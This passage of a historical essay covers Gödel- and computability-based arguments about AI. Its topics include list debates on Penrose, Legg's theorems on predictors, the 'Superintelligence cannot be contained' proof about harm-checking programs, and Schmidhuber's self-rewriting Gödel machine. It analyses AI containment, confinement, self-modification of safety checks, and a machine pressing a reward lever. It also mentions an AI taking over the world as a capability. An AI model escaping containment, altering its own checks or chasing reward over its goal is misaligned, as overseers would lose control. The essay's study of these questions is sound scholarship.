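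Moravec's more lasting suggestion is that an inconsistent system can still work well. According to the robot, Penrose copes with the sentence by dividing himself into an observer, who agrees that the sentence is true, and the "Penrose" it mentions, who does not believe it. The combined system works well because it keeps its contradictory beliefs apart. The robot's real-world example is a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems of geometry. Before trying to prove a statement, the program drew a numerical diagram and dropped the statement if the diagram did not fit. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, so the diagrams could contradict both the axioms and each other. The diagrams still made the program much better at finding proofs.

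### Finney, Clark and Marttila on the Extropians list

In November 1997 the argument came up on the Extropians list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. It grew out of a discussion of the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets that standard set theory leaves open. Clemmensen (1997) said the digression was very much on topic because it was relevant to whether computers could be intelligent and whether uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, was feasible.

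Leevi Marttila asked Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote many of the posts, whether a machine could escape Penrose's argument by using random input. Finney (1997), who admitted that he had only skimmed Penrose's book, thought this conceded too much. Ordinary programs can generate numbers that, as far as anyone knows, no one could distinguish from random ones, even with all the computing power in the universe. A machine that uses such a generator is still a formal system, so if only true randomness could make a machine conscious, there would have to be something magical about true randomness. Penrose also thought that randomness made no difference, though he drew the opposite conclusion. Finney preferred to answer the argument on its own terms, writing that everyone accepts that machines have limits and that "the absurdity is the claim that humans have none".

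Penrose claims that no program captures the particular limits people have, not that people have no limits. In his remark, Finney briefly states the first of the two common answers but does not prove it.

In *Penrose*, John Clark (1997) argued that Gödel's theorem applies neither to people nor to an intelligent program. He accepted that at the lowest level a brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, and that nobody can step outside the rules at that level. But he thought the conscious mind works at a higher level, with billions of rules of thumb such as "if A and B, then usually something close to C", which people can drop when they stop working. He concluded that the mind at this level is not a formal system.

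Finney answered on Penrose's behalf that a program that uses rules of thumb still runs on a machine whose designers specified every operation. Once someone defines exactly what it means for the simulated mind to believe a mathematical statement, they can in principle set up a formal system that yields every belief the mind could ever have. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the simulated mind cannot believe. The same reasoning may not work for a brain, because nobody fully understands the physics that brains run on.

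Ramez Naam, who worked at Microsoft, objected that if incomplete physics is an excuse for brains, it is an excuse for computers too. Finney replied that engineers build computers so that unknown physical effects don't matter, whereas nobody knows which details of a neuron matter. He found Penrose's physics very speculative and thought people took it seriously only because the Gödelian argument was "surprisingly well accepted". Moravec had earlier imagined robots remembering that the argument had been defeated soon after Penrose's first books.

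The most useful idea in the thread came from Marttila (1997), who proposed a program that is inconsistent but gives the right answer for some percentage of theorems. The simplest version would number all the theorems and call the even-numbered ones true, which is useless. A better version would judge a remarkable number of theorems correctly without a proof, as a good mathematician does before finding a proof.

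This made Finney withdraw his claim of the day before. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, and Marttila's program plainly would not do that. So a system that listed the program's beliefs would not contain the whole of logic and arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Finney thought people are like this too. They can follow only proofs of limited length, and they make mistakes. When they find a contradiction in their beliefs, they give up one of the beliefs or keep the conflicting ones apart, rather than "melt down" and believe everything. Moravec's robot had noticed something close to this in Penrose.

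A reasoner of this kind falls outside Gödel's theorem as logicians usually state it, but it still has limits. Because the halting problem is undecidable, a program that asserts only truths must miss some true statements of the form "A never stops", whatever its method. A program that is sometimes wrong can assert them all, but its assertions are less reliable. Marttila's idea therefore shows how a machine could resemble a fallible human mathematician, but Penrose's argument is about an idealised one. Finney saw this, and expected Penrose to reply that mathematicians as a community can check long proofs and correct individual errors. He left it to the list to judge how persuasive that reply was.

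Marttila then asked why someone shouldn't program a computer to guess the way people do. Finney mentioned Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat had built around such guesses in the early 1980s. Finney also gave the address of the online symposium on *Shadows*, which contained Moravec's review, critiques by Chalmers and the AI pioneer John McCarthy, and Penrose's rebuttal.

In January 2002 Finney wrote that Penrose's argument had been "refuted so many ways it is amazing that anyone even bothers any more", but he did not accept every refutation. He was responding to a paper in which John Collins argued that an artificial mathematician, like any research scientist, must be free to ask its employer questions. According to Collins, Penrose can give the machine a definite Gödel sentence only by sealing it off with the answers prepared in advance. But adding answers changes the system and therefore its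 Gödel sentence, which may prompt new questions, and so on without end. Finney replied that a Gödel sentence is a self-contained formula with nothing to clarify, and that he had entered many mathematics contests in which there was nobody to ask.

### Kurzweil's critics and Yudkowsky's noncomputable consciousness

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the case for superhuman machines to a much larger audience. His dispute with his critics began at the Telecosm technology conference in 1998 and continued in a book of essays, *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). The best-known critic was Searle, whose objection concerned understanding and consciousness and did not rely on Gödel. In March 1999, More (1999) posted *When Humans are Obsolete (MSNBC)* to the Extropians list, passing on a news article about Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and two other new books on intelligent machines.

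In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said he thought consciousness was noncomputable. This was an unlikely view for him, since he had predicted in 1996 that a Singularity would come by 2021 and wanted to build a superhuman AI himself. Another member, Joe Jenkins, called the statement highly controversial for the list and asked for an argument.

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had believed in strong AI until he tried to define, without reference to any observer, what it means for a physical process to run a given program. He failed, and concluded that Turing had formalised human reasoning rather than physical law. The difficulty, which does not involve Gödel, is that someone has to decide which physical states stand for which program states before a lump of matter can be called a computer. With a sufficiently contrived scheme, almost anything can count as running almost any program. If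 consciousness consists in running a program, then whether something is conscious seems to depend on the observer.

Crocker (1999) pointed out that even if this was right, it had little bearing on artificial consciousness, because Turing's limits hold only for a small class of machines and engineers could reproduce whatever the brain does in special hardware. Yudkowsky agreed completely. He thought AIs might start out unconscious but would soon design "superneurons" that worked better than human neurons, and would end up more conscious than people. In the same post he wrote that an AI should learn to leave the outside world alone until it was an infallible superintelligence. Despite his doubts about machine consciousness, he still thought a machine could be powerful enough to need precautions.

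Yudkowsky had also cited Penrose and Hameroff. Anders Sandberg objected that neuroscientists rejected their biology. Yudkowsky replied that he gave them the benefit of the doubt on facts but completely disagreed with their reasoning. Sandberg (1999) argued that their reputations mattered little because neither was a neuroscientist, and that the list should look at the theories and the evidence. Yudkowsky still trusted them not to invent phenomena, but expected that someone would eventually disprove their proposed mechanism.

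On 26 March Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, turned the disagreement into three statements that all seem true but cannot all be:

- A. Whether a physical system is running a particular program is a matter of interpretation.
- B. Running the right program is enough to create any conscious being.
- C. Whether a conscious being exists is an objective fact.

If B is true, whether a mind exists depends on which program is running. By A, which program is running is a matter of interpretation, so the existence of a mind would be too, which contradicts C. Yudkowsky rejected B. Finney associated Moravec with rejecting C, which means accepting that, from some points of view, a sofa contains Einstein's consciousness as much as his brain did.

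Finney leaned towards rejecting A. Matching a sofa's physical states to Einstein's thoughts takes an enormously elaborate scheme, while a much simpler one works for his brain. Finney hoped to measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. He also listed the problems with this approach. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Its value depends partly on the choice of programming language, so someone could choose a language that favours the sofa. It also gives a matter of degree where one might want a yes or no.

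Yudkowsky called this one of the best summaries of the dilemma he had seen. He still rejected B, partly because he expected physics to turn out noncomputable, but said that an objective definition of running a program would make him reconsider. A few days later Bostrom (1999), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, mentioned a definition by Chalmers that might work, which requires the causes and effects within the physical system to match the structure of the program. Bostrom imagined copying a computer's memory at each moment of a ten-second simulation of a mind and storing the copies in a row of chips. The row has the same pattern as the original process, but no chip causes the state of the next, so the row is presumably not conscious. Dai (1999) was not so sure, and thought that even a single chip might have a conscious experience.

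Yudkowsky did not explain exactly how this fitted with his plans until June. Finney asked whether he meant that a working, conscious AI was impossible. Yudkowsky replied that consciousness would need special hardware, but that human-level intelligence almost certainly would not. He thought consciousness was an objective fact, and that something which was only a matter of interpretation could not produce it. He considered intelligence itself a matter of interpretation, so a computer could have it, and he saw "no reason why I can't construct a transhuman AI".

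Two days later Finney raised the possibility that computation is too weak to produce minds like ours. Yudkowsky answered, "Minds? No. Qualia? Yes." Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain feels. He called Penrose's argument from Gödel silly and said that many people had demolished it, but he thought Penrose happened to be right about noncomputability. He thought an unconscious machine might need far more computing power than a brain, but would be capable of every kind of thinking that people do. This is an unusually pure form of the second common answer, since Yudkowsky granted that people had something no program could have but denied that lacking it would hold a program back.

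Finney asked what test could show that an intelligent being had no qualia, and wondered whether he himself might lack them in Yudkowsky's sense. This was a weak point in Yudkowsky's position, because in the same post he had insisted that anything real must be detectable by experiment but had also described qualia as an odd side effect that human minds hardly use.

Yudkowsky held on to some version of the view for a few more years. In March 2001, on SL4, a newer mailing list on superintelligence, he said there was a good possibility that qualia were noncomputable, but denied that this had anything to do with Gödel. Mitchell Porter quoted this statement in *noncomputability* (2001) and thought Yudkowsky was using the word "noncomputable" in an unusual sense. Porter separated two questions: whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of, and whether a Turing machine could predict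 the system's behaviour. He thought the simplest position was to answer yes to both, which would mean that a computer could simulate a conscious brain perfectly without being conscious.

In October 2004 another member of SL4 noticed that Yudkowsky's web pages seemed to contradict each other on whether the human mind is computable. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Human mind Turing computable according to Eliezer*, replied that he had once been "a Penrosian noncomputationalist" and had changed his mind around late 2002. He said he had found a mysterious gap in his knowledge and looked for a mysterious substance to fill it, as earlier scientists had done with phlogiston in chemistry and the vital force in biology. He recalled reasoning that consciousness must be noncomputable because people understood computation so well and consciousness so badly. In his 1999 posts he had given a more technical reason,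 that no one had managed to define what it means to run a program, and he did not say in 2004 that anyone had solved that problem.

### Chalmers's reply in 2010

People could reject Penrose's argument without expecting superintelligence soon. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys opposed both Penrose and Kevin Warwick in his London talk *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (2000). Warwick, a professor, had warned that AI would come soon and might enslave or exterminate people. Humphrys thought AI was possible but extremely hard, and wondered whether there would be a robotic chimpanzee by 2100. Chalmers also separated possibility from timing in his 2010 article on the Singularity, where he allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

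In one argument that human-level AI will arrive, Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that an emulation that behaves as a person does would be a human-level AI. He reads Lucas as denying that the brain is only a machine, and Penrose as denying that a computer could emulate it. He thinks both are wrong, but here he sets the question aside and refers readers to his 1995 review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. Even if the brain uses non-algorithmic processes, engineers could try to build them into an AI, because an intelligence explosion does not require the AI to be a computer program.

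Crocker had made the same point on the Extropians list eleven years earlier. It works against Penrose because he regards the brain as physical. But if Penrose is right, faster computers and better programs will never be enough, and human-level AI has to wait until somebody finds the new physics and learns to engineer with it. Chalmers does not discuss this consequence. The reply defends the conclusion that superintelligence is possible, but not forecasts that rely on progress in ordinary computing.

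Chalmers answers Searle's objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. A system whose outputs appear superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical, which nobody can reproduce, affects how the brain works. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled. He also argues that if evolution, a process without foresight, produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people should be able to do it too, and probably much faster. He does not find it very plausible that humans happen to be at the upper limit of intelligence, or that human-level intelligence is the most that people can build.

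A later part of the article comes closest to showing that a machine can surpass people without surpassing them at everything. Chalmers wanted an argument that would work even if there is no such thing as general intelligence. It requires only one ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. If people can build a system that is better at it than they are, that system can build a better one, and so on. Other abilities will grow too if they are linked to the first. Chalmers mentions doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world as candidates, but says that whether a given ability is linked in this way is a substantive question.

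Chalmers does not apply this argument to Gödel, but it applies easily. Even if Penrose is right that no program will ever match mathematicians at recognising that certain computations run forever, a series of programs could still become better and better at writing programs, unless that skill depends on the missing one. Penrose's argument gives no reason to think that it does. The series could stall for other reasons. Each gain might lead to a smaller one, such as 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers considers this the most promising place to attack the case for an intelligence explosion.

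## The case that no advanced AI can be proved safe

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the name Friendly AI for a superintelligence built to benefit people and to keep doing so. He hoped for a mathematical proof that a particular design would meet this description. From 2006 onwards, several writers replied that the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice made such a proof impossible. Unlike Penrose, they accepted that machines could surpass people, but they doubted that anyone could establish beforehand how such a machine would behave.

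### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

The most rigorous early result concerns prediction rather than safety. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each symbol before it appears. Shane Legg was then at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so his results hold however fast the hardware is.

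The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had already described an ideal method that learns every sequence a program can generate. The method is short and elegant, but no program can carry it out. Legg asked whether there is an equally elegant method that a program can carry out.

Legg measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which Finney had hoped to use to tell Einstein's brain from a sofa. Here, the complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it. The sequence 010101… never ends, but its complexity is low because a few instructions generate it. A sequence that no program generates has infinite complexity. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. His results therefore hold only up to some constant, written c below.

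No predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate, because anyone who has the predictor can use it to construct a sequence that it fails to learn. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same technique, called diagonalization.

1. Take any predictor p. Find out what it guesses before it has seen anything, and make the first symbol the opposite.
2. Show p that symbol, find out its next guess, and write the opposite again.
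3. Continue forever. Every guess that p makes about this sequence is wrong.
4. A program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c.

Letting p guess at random does not help. The program that writes the sequence can compute which symbol p is less likely to guess and write that one, so p does no better than chance.

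Now suppose p learns every sequence with complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p must have complexity greater than n, since otherwise p would learn it. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in unbroken 0s, however complicated its beginning.

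Powerful predictors do exist, and Legg constructs one for each n. He gives a program one number, h, the count of programs of length n or less that write endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs up to that length side by side until h of them have written enough symbols, then copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. But no program can calculate h from n. If one could, a short program could do that calculation and then act as the predictor, and Legg's theorem rules out a short predictor of such power.

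Legg also shows, with an argument modelled on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's theorem, that mathematicians who came across a powerful predictor could not prove that it works.

1. Choose a consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, and a large number n. Write a program that searches F's proofs for one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If the search succeeds, the program prints that predictor.
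2. The search program is short. It contains the rules of F, which do not get longer as n grows, and the number n itself, which takes only about log n bits to write down.
3. Suppose the search finds a predictor p. Then a short program produces p, so p has low complexity, and F can verify this.
4. F can also prove the theorem that powerful predictors are complex. It therefore proves that the complexity of p is at least about n.
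5. If n is large enough, these two conclusions contradict each other. F is consistent, so the search never succeeds.

Above some threshold, then, F cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power, although infinitely many do. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of F the threshold would be around 1,000 bits, roughly the length of one typed sentence. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also extended the result to programs that learn to maximise a reward, because they have to predict which actions will bring one.

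However, all the difficulty comes from sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard drew out the practical consequence in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. For n above 400, 2ⁿ is larger than that. So this simple predictor can learn any sequence that anything in our universe could generate, although it would take far too long to run. Whether an efficient predictor could do the same remained an open question. Legg's theorem therefore does not show that the predictors people would want to build are beyond mathematical analysis.

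### Legg's sketch for Friendly AI

In September 2006 Legg wrote about Friendly AI on his blog. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) cites two of his posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" of 9 September and "Unprovability of friendly AI" of 15 September. The second contained a sketch of a proof, which later writers describe only briefly and at second hand.

According to Hibbard, Legg argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard countered that intentions have to exist in some physical form, so a proof that an AI keeps them is also a proof that it achieves something in the physical world.

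This objection is correct, but the proof it requires is much weaker than the kind Legg's sketch ruled out. In a proof about a program, engineers can assume that the computer executes its instructions correctly, then test that assumption and add spare hardware in case of faults. To prove that an AI's program never replaces one goal with another, they do not need to know whether the AI will cure a disease or win a war.

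A reader commenting on Artir's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016), a post on the blog Nintil, interpreted the sketch differently. In this interpretation, proving that an AI is both powerful and safe would include proving that it is powerful, which incompleteness rules out. The reader pointed out that a safety proof can instead assume that the AI is powerful. It can have the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe", and the argument doesn't rule out such a proof.

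Artir wrote that Legg's sketch "wasn't solid" and distinguished it from the theorem about predictors, which had been through academic review. None of these accounts names the person who found the flaw or reports what Legg concluded from it. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected on practical grounds. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to be the first to build one.

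### Rice's theorem and rules of behaviour

By about 2010, people debating Friendly AI on internet forums were citing Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. In one exchange, a participant suggested building an AI that could not rewrite itself, proving it friendly, and then asking it to design a more powerful successor, which people would check in turn. Another replied that each successor would be harder to understand than the last. This second participant took Rice's theorem to suggest that people could not prove the necessary properties of a finished system without knowing how its designer had made it, but considered proving things about a system while constructing it a completely different problem.

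The first participant answered that the AI that designed the successor would have to supply a proof, and people would only have to check it. If the AI could not supply one, nobody would have a reason to trust the design. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to this plan, since checking a proof is mechanical. The other participant's remaining worry was that the plan works only if the first AI already wants its successor to have the same goals.

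Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, worked out in full the appeal to Rice's theorem. In his model, an agent alternates between acting and perceiving, and its history is the record of its actions and perceptions so far. A set of rules sorts all possible histories into Good and Bad. The rules must forbid something, and they must always leave a Good action available to an agent that has behaved well so far. Jilk then asks whether a given agent, starting from any Good history, always chooses a Good action. Because some agents do and some do not, and the answer depends only on what the agent's program computes, Rice's theorem implies that no program can answer the question for every agent. Jilk calls the result unsurprising and notes that Yudkowsky had mentioned the essence of it in 2008.

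The result still allows proofs about particular agents. An agent that never does anything, for example, is easy to verify. But Jilk expected such proofs to be extremely laborious for an agent with general intelligence. Its programmers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and if the agent learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might perceive.

To reduce this work, Jilk considered adding a small program that examines each action the agent proposes and replaces any that breaks the rules. Programmers would have to verify only this program, and they could keep it when the agent's own code changed. But the program must be able to apply the rules, and this becomes a problem when the agent proposes to build a successor. The rules should permit only successors that will obey them, but whether an arbitrary successor will do so is undecidable. Jilk acknowledges that the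 agent could install the same program in every successor, but this would limit the kinds of successor it could build.

Jilk's most serious objection is that people care about the results of an agent's actions, and proving that those results will be good would require a complete model of the physical world and the people in it. This problem has little to do with computability. A rule against killing humans could list methods of killing, but the list would be incomplete, or it could forbid the agent to cause a death, but then someone would have to define "cause". Jilk argues that verifying an agent's abstract reasoning about such rules verifies its intentions but not what it will do. Yudkowsky had told Legg that he wanted to prove things about intentions, so on this point the two sides disagreed about how much such a proof would be worth.

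### The theorem about deciding harm

The best-known argument of this kind comes from six computer scientists, who released it as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues 2016). The journal version (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues 2021) has the same title, theorem and proof. Despite the title, the theorem is about whether a program can decide if other programs will do harm.

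Alfonseca and colleagues start from a favourable case, in which people have defined exactly what counts as harming humans. They then suppose that a program called Harm can take any program R and any input D, always finish, and correctly report whether running R on D will harm humans. They show that Harm cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem.

The proof uses the earlier construction for a program that prints 1, with harm in place of printing. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, the proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then harms humans. T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world, so running it harms no one. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I, and Harm's output for HaltHarm shows whether T stops.

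According to the paper's abstract, strict containment is impossible because it would require simulating the superintelligence's program. The proof does not need this claim, because it rules out every method that always gives the right answer, including methods that only read the program's text.

So far the theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input can contain any program and data, and that at least one of its operations harms humans and takes a finite time. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which they define as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

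The assumption is meant to answer someone who wants to check only one machine. If that machine carries out whatever program it receives as input, questions about it include every case of the halting problem, so even a checker built for that machine fails. But the assumption gives the machine only the ability to simulate every program. It could still refuse to carry out a harmful instruction, just as a person can read a recipe for poison without making it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, mainly objects that engineers need answers about particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, has since argued that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite machines either.

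The argument also depends on its definition of containment, which requires the checker to let every harmless program run. A checker that blocks all doubtful cases therefore does not qualify. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice people can at best make the error rate as small as they like, but never zero. This is true if the checker must always answer yes or no. A checker that can answer "don't know" can avoid errors entirely, though it will hold back some harmless programs.

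The same paper also claims that people might not even know when superintelligence has arrived. It treats "displays superintelligence" as a non-trivial property of programs and concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can recognise it. This is weaker than it sounds, because Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, however slowly, and a machine that took a billion years over each answer would hardly count as superintelligent. Once the definition includes a time limit, the theorem may no longer apply. Even where it does apply, it rules out only a test that would examine any program in advance and always give the right answer. People can still recognise a superintelligence by watching it do things that no person can do.

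Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, works for some programs, but they say these belong to highly restricted classes, such as software for scheduling trains. They think that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. To show how hard it would be to verify such a machine, they compare the task with finding busy beavers, here meaning the Turing machines that write the most symbols before they stop. Among machines with five states, the record holder wrote 4,098 symbols, but every attempt to prove that about 40 others run forever had failed. They reason that a superintelligence must be harder to analyse than these tiny machines.

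In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. The theorem still holds, because it concerns machines of all sizes at once. As the authors themselves explain, people can solve the problem for any given number of states, but the algorithm required becomes more complex without limit as that number grows. Legg had found a similar relationship between predictors and the sequences they can learn.

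The journal version appeared in January 2021, and news headlines announced that calculations showed superintelligent AI would be impossible to control. That goes well beyond the theorem, which does not rule out building a particular superintelligence that people can control, or even one that they can prove harmless. The paper is more cautious than the headlines. It notes that billions of programs run on connected computers without a proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and that people still use their phones with confidence. It leaves open whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and says that computability theory cannot settle the question.

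### Opposite advice

Writers who doubted that advanced AI could be proved safe gave opposite advice because they made different assumptions about how likely harm was, what would be lost by delaying, and whether rival developers would wait for a proof. A theorem about what programs can decide does not settle any of these questions.

Artir argued that research on Friendly AI might be futile. His main claim was that nobody would design a provably Friendly AI. He based this on an analogy with Legg's theorem about predictors, suggesting that people can perhaps prove simple agents friendly but not complex ones. He added that even if a provably Friendly design existed, some developers would ignore it, and that the makers of the first superintelligence would not have time to stop them. He expected the first superintelligence to come from someone tinkering with advanced code, much as tinkerers had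 begun the Industrial Revolution with little help from science.

The analogy is doubtful, because Legg's theorem limits proofs that a program is powerful, which does not imply the same limit on proofs that a program is safe. The argument about rival developers does not depend on the analogy, but it is about politics and would apply even if proofs of safety were easy. Artir still told a reader that people should be doing the research, although he was more than 86 percent sure that no reasonable way of making a superintelligence safe, other than confining it, would come about. He later added a note to the post saying that he had become more optimistic.

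Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building a system called OpenCog, concluded that safety would have to be achieved by means other than proof. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). The "scary idea" was that building an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Supporters of the Institute had told him they hoped his project would fail.

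Goertzel doubted that such a proof was feasible, for reasons other than undecidability. He argued that a proof about a real computer relies on the laws of physics, which physicists may revise, and that nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any system with limited computing power must be somewhat unpredictable to be highly intelligent. He thought a safety proof might be possible in principle for GOLEM, a design he had sketched, but GOLEM would need far too much computing power to be practical.

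He advised building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics by experiment, and then deciding whether to go further or pause. He thought that a long delay would lead to deaths that advanced AI could prevent. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that guaranteed Friendliness was "not achievable", though they would love to be wrong, and proposed nine ways to improve the odds. One was to ensure that the first stages of self-improvement happen slowly and with a lot of human involvement. Another was to develop advanced AI sooner rather than later, before people who cared little about ethics had enough computing power to rush ahead.

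Jilk's more modest advice was that researchers should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about general AI, because he thought comparisons with perfect safety distract people from the risks they can reduce. He wrote that careful design could improve the odds, but that to a significant extent "we will simply have to take our chances".

Alfonseca and colleagues quote advice from 2012 by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, that nobody should ever release an AI from confinement, "regardless of circumstances". Yampolskiy agreed with Yudkowsky that people should study the control problem in great detail before accepting that it has no solution. But he came to believe that it has none, and argued that people should not develop advanced AI without a proof that they can control it.

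Yampolskiy and the Singularity Institute both held that building a superintelligence without a proof of its safety is too dangerous, a premise that Goertzel rejected. Yampolskiy thought that no such proof was possible, so he saw the premise as a reason not to build a superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky thought that a proof might be possible if people designed the machine from the beginning with the proof in mind.

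## The case that incompleteness is a design problem for self-improving machines

A safety proof covers only the program it was written for. If that program can rewrite itself, the proof will soon be out of date unless the program checks each new version to the same standard. To do so, it has to prove things about a program that reasons as it does, and Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem apply to such proofs. From 2003 onwards, a few researchers treated this as a design problem. In their view, a carelessly designed machine may approve bad changes to itself or refuse good ones, but incompleteness neither rules out superintelligence nor makes safety hopeless.

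### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Legg, named his design after Gödel. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and sends outputs, for example to a robot's motors. Its goal is to maximise its expected total reward over the rest of its life. Its initial software combines an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world from the start and may be quite poor, with a proof searcher that runs alongside it.

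1. **Axioms.** The programmers supply axioms that describe what each hardware instruction does to the memory, what actions cost, what they know about the environment, the laws of arithmetic and probability, and the goal. Further axioms describe the starting software itself. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
2. **Proof search.** The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can lengthen a proof only in a few fixed ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so they cannot insert an invalid step. They can also propose a rewriting program, which would change the machine's software.
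3. **Target theorem.** The searcher looks for a proof that running the proposed rewriting program at a certain time gives higher expected reward than leaving the software alone and searching further.
4. **Rewrite.** When it finds such a proof, the machine waits for the stated time and hands over control. The rewriting program may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof-writing programs. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program three instructions long gets a thousandth of the time in each round, and each round is twice as long as the last. The search therefore takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would take alone. That constant can be enormous, but the machine may find a proof that a faster searcher is worth having. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal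 Reinforcement Learners* (2005) gives this as the main advantage over a design by his colleague Marcus Hutter, which examines every proof up to a fixed length before it acts. Hutter's machine can never alter that procedure, so it cannot remove the delay.

A machine that improves itself step by step might take a small gain now and so miss a larger one later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to rule this out. It states that any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof takes a few lines. The target theorem compares running the rewriting program with continuing to search, and the value of continuing to search already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. If a much better rewrite were about to turn up, waiting would be worth more and the target theorem would be false.

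The same comparison covers all the later effects of a rewrite. A change that helped at first but led to a disastrous change later would have a low expected reward, so the machine could not prove it useful. The machine also cannot simply swap its goal for an easier one, because it evaluates the swap by its current goal. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of stability for Friendly AI, but Schmidhuber's design does nothing to ensure that the original goal is good.

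Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine's rewrites are sure to be improvements only if the axioms, including those about the outside world, are also true. His theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, so a Gödel machine that searched forever without changing any of its instructions would still satisfy it.

Schmidhuber admits that, because of incompleteness, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. One can also construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". Nor is he much worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns what programs do over infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. He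 also gives an example in which the proof is easy. Suppose the machine is going through a long preparation that brings no reward, and its axioms state that pressing a lever gives the maximum reward every time. A short proof then shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

His remark about humans applies only to people who also refuse to act without proof, but engineers adopt new methods because the methods have worked in tests. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a Gödel machine could not even provisionally adopt RSA, a common encryption method, without a proof that nobody can break it.

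### The thread of October 2004

In October 2004 Yudkowsky started a discussion called "A difficulty with AI reflectivity" on SL4 and on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He used the Gödel machine to illustrate a problem that he thought any self-improving AI would face. He argued that before the machine could replace its proof verifier, the part that checks whether a proof is valid, it would have to prove that if the new verifier accepts a statement P, then P is true. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general about a verifier as strong as its own.

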